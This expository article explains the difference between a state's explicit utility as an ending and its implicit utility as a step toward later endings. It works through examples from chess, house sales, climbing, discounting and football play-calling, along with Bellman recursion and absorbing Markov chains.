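# Explicit and implicit utility: what a state is worth as an ending and as a step on the way

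## Two ways to value the same state

A game of chess ends in a win, a draw or a loss, which the rules score as one point, half a point or zero. The rules give no score to a position in the middle of a game, but players still call it good or bad, roughly meaning that the game is likely to go well or badly from there. Decision theory and the theory of agents treat this as a general feature of problems that take several steps. A situation can have one value as an ending, its *explicit utility*, and another as a step on the way to a later ending, its *implicit utility*.

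The second value is harder to define. Abramson (1987), in *The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games*, complained that nobody had adequately defined the static evaluation function, the part of a game-playing program that scores a position from features visible on the board. Frank (1993), in *Rational abstract search*, raised a similar question about a single event, asking what it is worth to capture the enemy queen. That depends on what the player gives up for the capture, how much thinking time it uses and what happens afterwards, and the player knows none of this yet. Frank proposed imagining all the complete histories of the game in which the capture happens and averaging their utilities, weighted by how probable the player thinks each history is. On this account, the capture's worth comes entirely from the histories it belongs to.

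### The terms

*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013) sets out a problem in the usual way for research on search: a set of states, a set of operators that lead from one state to another, an initial state, and a set of goal states. A *state* is a description of the situation that contains everything relevant to what can happen next. In chess, this includes more than the arrangement of the pieces, because the right to castle depends on whether the king has already moved. Frank adds that the usual notion of a game state leaves out the clock and the players' frame of mind. Both can matter. For example, the same board is a worse situation with ten seconds left than with an hour.

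An *episode* is a sequence of states and actions that runs from a start state to a *terminal state*, where either the rules end the episode or the agent stops. Its length can be unknown in advance. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* gives taking coffee to a particular person as a likely example of an indefinite horizon, in contrast to planning for a fixed number of hours.

A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and it reflects both the agent's abilities and its intentions. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use a similar concept, the agent function, which maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action. In their model, which leaves out chance, the environment and the agent function together determine the whole history of states. Both are needed, so a chess position has no definite future, or even definite probabilities for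 different futures, until someone specifies who is playing.

The explicit utility of a state s, written U(s), is how good s is if the episode ends there. The implicit utility, written V(s), is the expected explicit utility of the ending that a given agent will reach from s. Somebody has to supply U, and V then follows from U, the probabilities in the environment and the agent's policy.

An expected utility is an average of the utilities of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities or, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts it, by the agent's credence, meaning its own degree of belief. Hansson and Mayer illustrate it with a choice between two ways of solving a puzzle. One gives a 55-move solution for certain, and the other depends on a coin toss, with 10 moves for heads and 90 for tails. The coin averages 50 moves, so someone who cares only about average length chooses it.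 A cautious person might give 10 moves a utility of 1.0, 55 moves 0.6 and 90 moves 0.0. For this person, the coin's expected utility is ½ × 1.0 + ½ × 0.0 = 0.5, so the certain solution is better at 0.6. A person desperate for a short solution, who gives 55 moves only 0.1, chooses the coin. Neither has made a mistake, because their utilities differ only in what they care about. The probabilities are also the agent's own, so, as Russell and Subramanian note, an agent can be perfectly rational in this sense without being omniscient.

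### One offer, two numbers

A decision-maker has to compare the two values when stopping is an option. In most mid-game positions there is no need to, since the player is not about to stop. But suppose a woman selling her house has an offer of £300,000 that lapses on Friday, and for simplicity she measures utility in pounds. If she accepts, the episode ends and she gets £300,000, which is the explicit utility of the offer. If she instead plans to let it lapse, and thinks she is equally likely to end up with £340,000 or £270,000, the implicit utility of her situation is £305,000.

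The two numbers depend on different facts, so neither is a rough estimate of the other. If the buyer adds £3,000 to the offer, the explicit utility rises by £3,000, but a seller who is going to let the offer lapse anyway gains nothing. If she hears that two more couples want to view the house, the prospects of waiting improve, but the offer on the table is worth the same as before.

There is a wrinkle in the definition that is easy to miss. V(s) is the value of what the agent will in fact do from s, and stopping at once is one of the things it may do. If the seller has already made up her mind to accept, the ending she will reach is this one, and V(s) equals U(s). So "implicit utility" does not quite mean "the value of carrying on". To decide between accepting and waiting, she has to compare U(s) with the V(s) that she would have under a policy of waiting. (A seller who must leave the country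 next week holds an offer with the same explicit utility and probably has much worse prospects if she waits.)

A chess player faces a similar choice when her opponent offers a draw. The position is worth half a point if she accepts and her expected score if she plays on.

### Similar distinctions under other names

Several fields make distinctions that overlap a good deal with the one between explicit and implicit utility, but none matches it exactly.

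Game theory distinguishes a payoff, which attaches to an ending and corresponds closely to explicit utility, from the value of a position. In a two-player game such as chess, that value is what a side can secure when both sides play perfectly. Frank's survey *Rational partial state-graph search* lists perfect play among the assumptions of minimax, the standard method for carrying values back from the far edge of a search to the current position. Implicit utility does not assume perfect play, so a position that is a theoretical win but that a beginner will nearly always lose has the value of a win in game theory and a low implicit utility for the beginner. The game-theoretic value may also be impossible to compute in practice. Farquhar (2004), in *Incremental Search Algorithms for On-Line Planning*, points out that the best first move in chess follows from the rules in principle, but that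 no practical agent could derive it. The word "value" is also ambiguous in this literature. Course slides from Penn Engineering, for example, sensibly define a single routine called "value" that returns the utility of a terminal state and works out a number for any other state from the states that can come next, so one name covers two quantities.

In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that improve their policies by trial and error, the corresponding pair is reward and value. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) describes the reward function as a signal to the agent of what is immediately good, and the value function as the reward the agent can expect to accumulate. Value closely matches implicit utility, but reward is a weaker match for explicit utility. The two coincide if the reward is zero at every step but the last. Otherwise, the agent also receives rewards along the way, and these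 differ from the worth of ending there. A cyclist who wins an intermediate sprint forty kilometres into a stage collects points for it, but those points do not measure how good it would be to stop there.

According to *Utility versus Reward function*, an agent receives a reward that depends on its actions and observations up to that moment, but it never receives utility. It can only make some states of the world more probable and others less. Explicit utility is utility in this sense, so a grandmother can care a great deal about an ending that she will not live to observe.

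The reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a received numerical signal, the reward, captures all that people mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than simply accept or reject it. Utilities can therefore be translated into rewards only under certain conditions.

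Philosophers distinguish intrinsic value, which is being good for its own sake, from instrumental value, which is being good for what it leads to. The best-known claim about intrinsic value is John Stuart Mill's view that the general happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, which Williams discusses in *The Limits of Utilitarianism*. An end in Mill's sense is different from an ending. A state has explicit utility as an ending because the evaluation stops there, whether or not anyone wants that state for its own sake. The seller's £300,000 has explicit utility because someone chose to end the episode at the sale, yet money is the standard example of something with only instrumental value, and she wants it for her next house. A pleasant walk to the station has intrinsic value but is not an ending.

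The closest parallel in recent informal writing is probably the distinction between terminal and proximal utility functions in Gooen's forum post *Distinctions when Discussing Utility Functions*. A *terminal* utility function is short and describes an agent's ultimate values. The post's toy example assigns 5 to a unit of one's own happiness, 3 to a unit of a family member's and 1 to a unit of "interestingness in the universe". A *proximal* utility function, which is in theory infinitely long, covers particular actions and states of the world, such as gaining a dollar (5), an average headache (−30) or seeing a relative smile (10). These numbers approximate how much each item affects the terminal values.

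Gooen's proximal values, like implicit utilities, derive from something more basic, but Gooen does not tie them to a policy or to the end of an episode. Both of the house seller's numbers, £300,000 and £305,000, are proximal in Gooen's sense. Two of the post's other distinctions are independent of this one and useful here. A utility function may be *precomputed*, with all its values worked out before use, or *on-demand*, with values worked out as decisions come up. An estimate may also rest on more or less deliberation, which Gooen grades by powers of ten. A snap intuition is D0, and the equivalent of a thousand hours of good research gives D3. The score of a finished chess game is precomputed and needs no deliberation, whereas the worth of a mid-game position is nearly always an on-demand estimate that more thought can change. Gooen also distinguishes the values a person started with from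 those modified by later experience, and a guess at someone's values from a function that a program runs.

One commenter on the post wondered whether the proximal kind was really a value function rather than a utility function, on the assumption that utility properly applies to whole courses of events. The commenter looked for support for that assumption, found none, and came to doubt that there was any coherent difference between the two. The two functions may not differ as mathematical objects, since each assigns numbers to things. But V may change when the agent's policy changes, while U does not.

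The literature on search has no single pair of names for this contrast. Hansson and Mayer write of outcomes and their utilities, and Frank of the expected utility of histories. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises a chapter by Russell and Wefald that uses "intrinsic utility" for something else, the worth of an action before subtracting anything for the time spent thinking about it. "Explicit" and "implicit" are best read as plain labels for a number that someone states outright and a number that is implied by other things. They do not mean "conscious" and "unconscious", or "written down" and "unwritten", though Gooen's use of "explicit" is closer to "written down".

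### Values in the division into states

U and V both assign numbers to states, so the world must be divided into states before either can be used. There is a philosophical argument that this division carries values of its own, which would mean that not everything an agent values shows up in what rewards it. The central case is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat with dairy, but when she plans a meal, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might eat something else.

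The ordinary view works for a machine designed to find its way out of hedge mazes. Its designer can fix the reward and then choose whatever simplified map gives good plans with little computation. The map needs to show the heights of the hedges if the machine will trim them, but not if it will only walk the maze. Someone who saw both maps could guess which machine used each one, but the maps only reflect goals that the designer had already chosen.

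According to this argument, people do not get their maps this way. Some divisions, such as the boundary between indoors and outdoors, seem to be common to everyone. Others come with a language. When people watch videos and press a key at each new event, French speakers are more likely than German speakers to press it when a moving figure changes direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Other divisions are left over from a person's past, because memory reorganises slowly when values change. The evidence for this last source is indirect and comes from general findings about memory. An observer could not work out these divisions from what a person finds rewarding today, but they have intelligible causes and steer the person's choices. On this argument, they are therefore part of what the person values, and Masha is ambivalent, whereas on the ordinary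 view she is a wholehearted atheist whose way of planning lunch is out of date.

On the ordinary view, she should resolve the conflict by updating how she plans. If the argument is right, she could equally well resolve it by moving her avowed values back towards the old ones.

The doubtful step in the argument is the one from "steers her choices" to "is part of what she values". A man who cares about birds might compare windows by the number of panes, although he knows that the coating makes far more difference to whether birds hit the glass, and so buy the wrong window. Most people would say that he cares about birds and planned badly, but the argument implies that he is ambivalent if he keeps doing it. Its author is unsure whether intuition supports the verdict in a reversed case, where a man picks up his brother's bird-minded categories by habit and thereby gains a reason to start caring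 about birds. The argument also applies only to agents with limited memory and computing power.

The argument's premise is less doubtful than its conclusion, and it applies to both kinds of utility. If the house seller's description of an offer records the price but not whether the buyer has the money, she cannot value a cash offer and a shaky one at the same price differently, either as an ending or as a step on the way.

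## Deciding where the episode ends and what each ending is worth

An implicit utility is an average over the endings that an agent may reach, so calculating one requires first deciding which states count as endings and giving each a number. Ranking the endings is not enough, because a chess player who prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss might or might not swap a certain draw for an even chance of winning or losing.

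### Utilities from choices between lotteries

Decision theorists get these numbers by asking people to choose between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Koenig and Simmons (1993) describe the usual procedure in *Utility-Based Planning*. The questioner sets the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, which is harmless because utility has no natural zero or unit. For any outcome in between, the questioner then asks for the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and playing a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the outcome's utility is also p.

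This gives a meaning to the utilities in Hansson and Mayer's puzzle, where the choice is between a certain 55-move solution and a coin toss for 10 moves or 90. The cautious person, who gives 55 moves a utility of 0.6, would give up the certain solution only for a better than 60% chance of the 10-move one. The desperate person, who gives it 0.1, would need only a better than 10% chance. The coin toss offers 50%, so the cautious person keeps the certain solution and the desperate person takes the toss.

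Neither of them values the coin by its average length. They should average the utilities of the endings, not the endings themselves. For the cautious person, a certain 50-move solution is worth more than 0.6, while a coin that averages 50 moves is worth 0.5. Averaging utilities and averaging lengths are sure to agree only for someone who loses the same utility with every extra move, and that person would value 55 moves at 35/80, or about 0.44.

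The gap between the two averages can be infinite. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and heads on toss i pays 2^i dollars. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the average payout (half of $2, a quarter of $4 and so on), so the average has no limit. Yet according to Koenig and Simmons, most people offer only around ten dollars for a ticket. Daniel Bernoulli explained this by proposing that people average the utility of the money. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth, someone with $1,000 should pay at most $10.95, and someone with $100 at most $7.79. Koenig and Simmons claim only that these figures are in the right range, not that people really have logarithmic utilities.

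Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, use a variant that keeps the odds even and changes the certain outcome. Their imaginary client wants tomatoes delivered to a warehouse. If he is indifferent between two tons for certain and an even chance of four tons or nothing, then two tons have half the utility of four. Asking the same question about an even chance of two tons or nothing gives the next point, and a few more questions give enough points to draw a curve. They warn that people may answer badly when the lottery contains something impossible, such as a single parcel that arrives again every hour.

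A person may also be unable to state utilities on demand. Hansson and Mayer suggest observing his choices and inferring his utilities from them. All these methods assume that the choices are consistent, and if a client's answers to the two kinds of question disagree, the procedures give the questioner no way to decide which to believe.

### Endings that belong to a longer episode

The rules of chess make a draw worth half a point, but a player need not value it at half a win. Suppose she can steer the game into either of two positions. From position A, she expects to win with probability 0.3, draw with probability 0.6 and lose with probability 0.1. From position B, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If she values a draw at 0.5, A is worth 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60 and B is worth 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45, so she should choose A.

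Now suppose that this is the last round and only a win will save her tournament. A draw is then worth no more than a loss, so B is better, at 0.40 to A's 0.30, although neither the positions nor the probabilities have changed. If d is the utility of a draw, A is worth 0.3 + 0.6d and B is worth 0.4 + 0.1d, so A is better when d is above 0.2.

In the second case, the episode that matters is the tournament, and the result of the game is an intermediate state. For example, if a draw leads to a play-off that she would win 30% of the time, the draw is worth 0.3, and A leads by 0.48 to 0.43. Against a stronger opponent, whom she would beat in the play-off only 10% of the time, the draw is worth 0.1, and B leads by 0.41 to 0.36. The draw's value is an explicit utility if the analysis stops at the end of the game, but an implicit utility in the longer episode, where it depends on how well she plays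 in play-offs.

A state is "terminal" relative to a chosen episode. Tournaments also have consequences, so an analyst has to stop somewhere. Stopping early does no harm if each ending's value reflects everything that the ending changes later.

Sometimes the analyst cannot work out that number. Koenig and Simmons imagine a designer entering a robot in a competition to find a coffee pot as quickly as possible. The designer wants to win and does not care whether a losing robot comes second or last. The robot is not much faster than its rivals and may be a little slower. If the designer knew the rivals well enough, they could value each finishing time by its chance of coming first. Since the designer does not, Koenig and Simmons suggest making the robot risk-seeking, meaning it accepts a worse average time in return for more variation. This attitude to risk is a rough substitute for the missing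 part of the episode.

### When the route matters as well as the destination

Two chess games with the same result usually have the same value, but two journeys to the same town may differ in value if one used twice as much fuel. Haddawy and Hanks therefore attach utility to a *chronicle*, a complete record of the state of the world over time.

Most research on automated planning at the time simply tested whether the goal held when the plan finished. Haddawy and Hanks found 67 papers with clearly defined planning algorithms in the proceedings of three conferences between 1992 and 1996, and 55 of them defined success this way. Under uncertainty, this means choosing the plan most likely to reach the goal. Haddawy and Hanks had shown earlier that this rule is guaranteed to agree with maximising expected utility only if utility has exactly two levels, one for every chronicle that ends with the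 goal achieved and one for every chronicle that does not. A person who wants to be on time, but would rather be five minutes late than five hours late, has at least three levels.

Their alternative keeps the goals but allows degrees of success. If the goal is to put a block on a red block, putting it on a block of another colour might score 0.7, and not putting it on any block scores 0. Goals can also have a deadline and a *horizon*, a time after which success is useless.

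In their main worked example, the client wants four tons of tomatoes in 240 minutes, and deliveries are worthless after 280 minutes. The weight of each minute in between falls steadily, from 40/820 in the first to 1/820 in the last. A delivery scores ten times its tonnage times the weight of its minute. One plan is equally likely to deliver one ton in each of the first two minutes or both tons in the first. Another has a 60% chance of delivering two tons in the second minute and a 40% chance of delivering them in the first. The expected utilities are 39.75/41 and 39.4/41, so the first plan is slightly better. Both plans deliver two tons, so a test of the final tonnage alone would rate them equal.

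The total score is a weighted sum of scores for the separate goals and for resources such as fuel, and the weights show how much of one the client would give up for another. Adding the scores works only if the worth of each item does not depend on the others. If a truck must be both fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., either is useless without the other, so Haddawy and Hanks treat the pair as a single goal. The client can value two goals independently even if achieving one makes the other less likely. For example, if the only road to the depot is muddy, it may be impossible for the truck to be both clean and at the depot, but the client can still value each independently.

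The resources can include the effort of finding the solution. Hansson and Mayer describe a general who must pick one of two colonels to draw up a battle plan. One promises a brilliant and safe plan in three days, and the other can produce a somewhat risky plan in under three hours. If both plans already existed, the general would almost certainly take the first. But he has to wait for whichever plan he chooses, so if time is short enough, he should pick the quicker colonel.

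They also tested a program that used a hypothetical user's preferences to choose how far ahead to search in a small sliding-tile puzzle. This user was about equally happy with a 20-move solution found in eight minutes, a 68-move solution found in six and a 93-move solution found in four. The user would therefore accept 48 extra moves to cut the time from eight minutes to six, but only 25 more to cut it from six to four.

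Hansson and Mayer draw the stronger conclusion that no agent that cares about computing time can guarantee the best solution. To be sure that no better path exists, the agent must examine moves off its path, and the time this takes makes its solution worse than the same path found without checking. The argument is valid, but the standard is harsh, since only an agent that already knew or guessed the path could find it without examining other moves. Their advice to give up the guarantee and maximise expected utility is more useful.

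### When the state must include the cost so far

If the route matters, U(s) can still be a function of the state, as long as the state records whatever matters about the route. In an example from Haddawy and Hanks, a client wants 100 tons of tomatoes and has no use for more. A delivery at 7 p.m. is valuable if nothing has arrived before it and worthless if 100 tons already have. The state should therefore include the total delivered so far, because that total affects what the ending is worth even if it doesn't affect what can happen next.

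The state doesn't need to include every running total. If each unit of cost matters equally, past costs lower the value of every option by the same amount, so the agent can ignore them when choosing. If the units don't matter equally, past costs can affect the choice, as in an example from Koenig and Simmons. Their agent gives a total cost C the utility −√C, so each further unit lowers utility by less than the one before. The agent reaches a state where it can either take a certain cost of 0.48 or face an even chance of a cost of 0.10 or 1.00.

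- If it has already paid 0.10, the certain option is worth −√0.58 = −0.762 and the gamble is worth −½(√0.20 + √1.10) = −0.748. The gamble is better.
- If it has already paid 1.00, the certain option is worth −√1.48 = −1.217 and the gamble is worth −½(√1.10 + √2.00) = −1.231. The certain option is better.

The agent should take past costs into account here because it cares about the total cost, which includes them. This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, where money already spent mistakenly influences a decision about the future. The agent cannot avoid the problem by converting each cost into a utility as it arises and adding up the results, because two costs of 0.5 would then come to −1.41, while the utility of the total is −1.

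Including the total makes planning slower. Koenig, Muise and Sanner point out in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* that it adds a practically continuous dimension to the set of states. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain outcomes.) But a strict limit on resources makes the total necessary. If a lunar rover must reach a target using no more than a fixed amount of energy, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the same spot on the Moon can be promising or hopeless depending on how much energy the rover has used.

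Liu and Koenig (2006), in *Functional Value Iteration for Decision-Theoretic Planning with General Utility Functions*, deal with this by letting the best action depend only on the current state and the total reward so far. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) reports a proof that the best policy needs only the current state, the accumulated total and, where later rewards count for less, the accumulated discount.

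Exponential utility functions are curved but don't require the agent to track the running total. For a risk-seeking agent, the utility of a total cost C is b^(−C), with b greater than 1. For a risk-averse agent, it is −b^(−C), with b between 0 and 1. A past cost P changes b^(−C) into b^(−P) × b^(−C), which multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number and so doesn't change their order. In the example above, with b = 4, the gamble is worth 0.560 and the certain option 0.514. A past cost of 1.00 divides both by four, so the gamble is still the better option. Koenig and Simmons, who build on work by Howard and Matheson from 1972, note that only linear and exponential utility functions have this property.

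They also show how to turn the costs into probabilities. With b = 2, an action that takes one minute halves the probability of each of its normal outcomes, and the remaining half becomes the probability of a dead end worth nothing. An ordinary planning program can then solve the altered problem, for example by folding back.

They tried the method on a problem with toy blocks. Moving a block takes one minute but works only one time in ten; otherwise, the block falls on the table. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works. An agent that does not seek risk chooses a plan that takes exactly six minutes. An extremely risk-seeking agent chooses a plan that takes 21 minutes on average but could finish in three.

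*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) still gives the exponential utility function a prominent role in the field. The function is convenient, but it gives the agent the same attitude to risk at every level of wealth. Koenig and colleagues object that risk-averse people usually become less so as they grow wealthier, and that exponential functions cannot represent realistic deadlines.

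Such a function can also favour plans that may never finish. With b = 2, a plan with an even chance of finishing at a cost of 1 or going on for ever is worth ½ × ½ = 0.25, whereas a plan that is certain to finish at a cost of 3 is worth only 0.125. Koenig and Simmons see nothing wrong with this under utility theory, since an infinite cost has a utility of 0 on this scale. If a designer finds the choice absurd, the function does not describe what he wants.

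### Episodes without an end

If an episode never ends, it has no terminal state for U to apply to. The usual solution is to give the agent a reward at each step and *discount* later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Without discounting, a reward of 1 at every step forever would add up to infinity. With γ = 0.9, it adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The arithmetic is the same as if each step carried a 10% chance of falling into a worthless dead end, as in the altered planning problem above.

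According to Koenig and colleagues, people often discount "purely for mathematical convenience", but even a small change in the discount factor γ can matter. Raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards from 100 to about 111 times the reward.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that some sensible preferences fit no fixed discount factor. A walker travels for ever in one direction along the side of a cliff, on a low, middle or high path. The walker can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Pitis assigns a utility to several possible walks and then looks for rewards that would reproduce them with γ = 0.9. The rewards that fit the other five walks give the wrong values for staying on the high path and for staying on the middle one:

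| Walk | Assigned utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, then down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path, one step's delay, then down | 70 | 70 |
| High path, then straight down to the low path | 70 | 70 |
| High path, one step's delay, then straight down | 60 | 60 |
| High path for ever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |

The high path should be better than the middle one by 50, but it comes out worse by 10, and changing γ does not help. The walk worth 70 from the middle path consists of one step along that path followed by a walk worth 80, so the reward for the step must be 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 70γ. A step along the middle path therefore earns 10 − 10γ more, which is positive for every γ below 1 and adds up to exactly 10 over an endless walk.

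These two walks start in different places, but a walker on the high path still faces a choice between staying there and jumping to the middle for good. With γ = 0.9, jumping is worth −20 and staying is worth −30, so jumping is the better choice in the model. Under a set of rewards and discounts that Pitis offers as consistent with all seven assigned utilities, jumping is worth −2 and staying is worth 50.

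In that consistent version, the discount depends on the state and the action. A step along the high path earns 25 and multiplies what follows by 0.5, while a step along the middle path earns 0 and multiplies what follows by 0.875. Pitis derives this more general form from seven axioms. Four are standard assumptions of expected utility theory, and the other three concern plans over time. The most important of those three is *dynamic consistency*, which requires an agent to rank the possible continuations of an action in the same order before and after taking it. Two utility scales that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero and their unit, so the utility of acting and then continuing must equal a constant plus the expected utility of the continuation times a positive multiplier. The constant acts as the reward and the multiplier as the discount. The axioms don't require the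 discount to be the same everywhere, and it can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering.

The axioms apply to preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, and Pitis admits that such preferences are hard to observe. An agent only chooses between policies from its current state, and nobody can observe an infinite walk. The cliff example therefore shows that a fixed discount factor rules out some coherent preferences, but not how common those preferences are.

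A model with a fixed discount factor can still value the best policy correctly. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one set of rewards gives the best policy its true utility from every state and also gives the right value to any single departure from it. On the cliff, the best policy is to go down at once, and the model with γ = 0.9 values this correctly from all three paths. The errors appear among policies that keep departing from the best one, where the model may rank a worse policy above a better one. Such a model can therefore have the correct optimal value in every state and still give the wrong implicit utility for an agent that never finds the best policy.

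## Deriving the value of intermediate states from expected endings

Once every ending has a utility, the implicit utility of any earlier state under a fixed policy follows from one formula:

V(s) = Σ P(z | s) × U(z).

The sum runs over every ending z, and P(z | s) is the probability that the agent finishes at z if it starts from s and follows its policy. *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock, 2003) gives the standard expected value of a single action in the same form. Here a whole policy replaces the single action.

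Pollock also draws the possible futures as a tree of scenarios, which can be used to calculate P(z | s). The probability of a scenario is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. The probability of an ending is the sum of the probabilities of the scenarios that reach it.

### One step at a time

Listing every scenario soon becomes impractical, but there is a shortcut. By the law of total expectation, an overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by the probability of each group. So sort the futures from s into groups according to the next state, s′. A state contains everything relevant to what can happen next, so the average within each group is simply V(s′), however the agent got there. This gives the recursion

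V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × V(s′),

where the sum now runs over next states, and V(z) = U(z) at every ending. The same result follows from the first formula by writing P(z | s) as Σ P(s′ | s) × P(z | s′) and adding up the endings first.

If the agent makes the best available choice at every step, the recursion needs a maximum over the actions a:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).

This is the Bellman equation, and its solution is the optimal value. Choosing the best action one step at a time gives the best complete policy because probabilities are never negative, so a better continuation from s′ can never make s worse. Ten decision points with two options each allow up to 1,024 policies, but the recursion requires only ten comparisons.

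An agent that can also stop has one more option:

V(s) = the larger of U(s) and the best Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).

For an agent that chooses well, a state's implicit utility is at least as high as its explicit utility. The house seller can accept £300,000 now, so her position is worth at least that much, and her prospects from waiting are worth slightly more, at £305,000.

The calculation has to start from the endings because each state's value depends on the values of the states after it. *Heuristic Search as Evidential Reasoning* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013) describes the version without chance, in which each final position gets its outcome as a label and each earlier position takes the label of its most preferred successor. Decision analysts call the version with chance "averaging out and folding back". Most interesting problems have trees far too large for this calculation, but a small tree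 shows how it works.

### The climbing example

A climber is at base camp. Going home now has a utility of 28. If she goes on, she reaches high camp with probability 0.8; otherwise the expedition ends with a utility of 0. From high camp she can turn back, which is worth 40, or try for the summit, which yields 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

| State | Stopping | Going on | Optimal value |
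|---|---|---|---|
| High camp | 40 | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 | 70 |
| Base camp | 28 | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 0 = 56 | 56 |

High camp comes first in the table because its value, 70, is used to calculate the value of base camp in the second row. The direct formula gives the same value for base camp. Under the policy of going on twice, she reaches the summit with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, fails below high camp with probability 0.20 and fails above it with probability 0.24. Only the summit has any utility, so base camp is worth 0.56 × 100 = 56.

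She has two other courses of action. Going home at once is worth 28, and going on with the firm intention of turning back at high camp is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32. Base camp therefore has three different implicit utilities under three policies, and 56 is the optimal one. (A climber with less skill or less resolve would have other values for the same camps.)

### States that can repeat

Folding back works when the agent never returns to an earlier state. Suppose instead that a player faces a round that she wins with probability 0.3, for a utility of 100, and loses with probability 0.2, for a utility of 0. With probability 0.5 the round is inconclusive and she plays it again. The value of the round now depends on itself:

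V = 0.5 × V + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.

Moving the V terms to one side gives 0.5 × V = 30, so V = 60. Adding up the possible endings confirms this, since she wins 30% of the time in the first round, 15% in the second, 7.5% in the third and so on, for a total of 60%. Inconclusive rounds change nothing, so one can also ignore them. Half of all rounds are conclusive and 30% of all rounds are wins, so she wins 60% of the conclusive ones.

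When several states lead into one another, each has its own equation, and the equations have to be solved together. Fixing a policy turns the problem into an *absorbing Markov chain*, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one and which eventually enters a state that it never leaves. Let the matrix A hold the probabilities of moving between intermediate states, and B the probabilities of moving from them to the endings. Let u list the utilities of the endings and v the values of the intermediate states. The recursion then reads v = Av + Bu. Subtracting Av from both sides gives (I − A)v = Bu, where I is the identity matrix, and so

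v = (I − A)⁻¹Bu.

The inverse equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on, and its entries are the expected numbers of visits to each intermediate state, counting the start as a visit. In the game with inconclusive rounds, A is 0.5, so the inverse is 2. The player plays two rounds on average, with a 0.3 chance of winning in each, which again gives 0.6.

*A Reinforcement Learning Based Approach to Play Calling in Football* (Biro and Walker, 2021) introduces its analysis of American football with a small model of this kind. The model has three intermediate states and two terminal states, WIN, worth 3, and LOSE, worth 0. In each intermediate state, the team chooses between two actions, P and Q. For example, action P in state 1 wins with probability 0.40, loses with probability 0.05, leads to state 2 with probability 0.15 and to state 3 with probability 0.10, and leaves the team in state 1 with probability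 0.30. Biro and Walker remove this self-loop by dividing the contribution of the other states by 0.7, the probability of leaving state 1.

They then guess the three values and recompute each from the others, always taking the better action, until the values stop changing. This takes about five rounds, even from poor guesses. The optimal values are 2.37, 1.94 and 1.68, and the best action is P in the first two states and Q in the third.

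The matrix formula reproduces these figures once the actions are fixed. A team that starts in state 1 spends an average of 1.67 plays there, 0.39 in state 2 and 0.45 in state 3. Its chances of winning on any one play in those states are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05, so its overall chance of winning is about 0.79, and 0.79 × 3 = 2.37.

In state 3, action Q is worth 1.68 and action P 1.35, even though Q wins at once only 5% of the time, against 10% for P. Q is worth more because it loses at once half as often (15% against 30%) and is more likely to take the team to state 1, where its prospects are much better.

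In Biro and Walker's next example, a player has three turns to move from the first of six positions to at least the fourth, and then gets three more turns to finish. The state must record the position, the turns left, and whether the extra turns are still to come. The player can never return to an earlier state, so a single pass backward from the endings is enough to calculate every state's value.

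### Probabilities and endings

All these calculations assume the probabilities are known. For real football, Biro and Walker estimate them from records of past plays. They argue that sparse data does little harm, because a rarely observed transition has a small probability and a rare state adds little to the average. That is reasonable for the value of an ordinary drive (one team's spell of possession). But a coach whose team is in a rare state needs the value of that state, which is estimated from the least data.

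The probabilities must also reflect what the action causes. Pollock gives an example where smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a gene both makes people want to smoke and predisposes them to cancer. Smokers then have more cancer than non-smokers, so an agent who uses the plain probability of cancer given smoking will decide not to smoke, even though abstaining doesn't reduce their risk of cancer. Pollock instead gives each possible background, gene or no gene, the probability it had before the action, and works out the consequences from there. Recording the gene in the state would also remove the problem. Football records could mislead in a similar way if teams tend to pass when they notice a defensive weakness that the state doesn't record.

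The derivation also assumes that the episode ends. If a state repeats with probability 1, the recursion reduces to V = V, and dividing by the probability of leaving means dividing by zero. An optional loop can also give the equation more than one solution. Suppose the climber can wait at high camp for as long as she likes without penalty. The equation for high camp becomes V = the largest of 40, 70 and V, which both 70 and 90 satisfy. A program that starts with a guess of 90 will stay there, although no policy earns more than 70. When no utility is negative, as here, the smallest solution is the right one. Biro and Walker can safely start from any guess in their five-state example because every action has some chance of ending the game.

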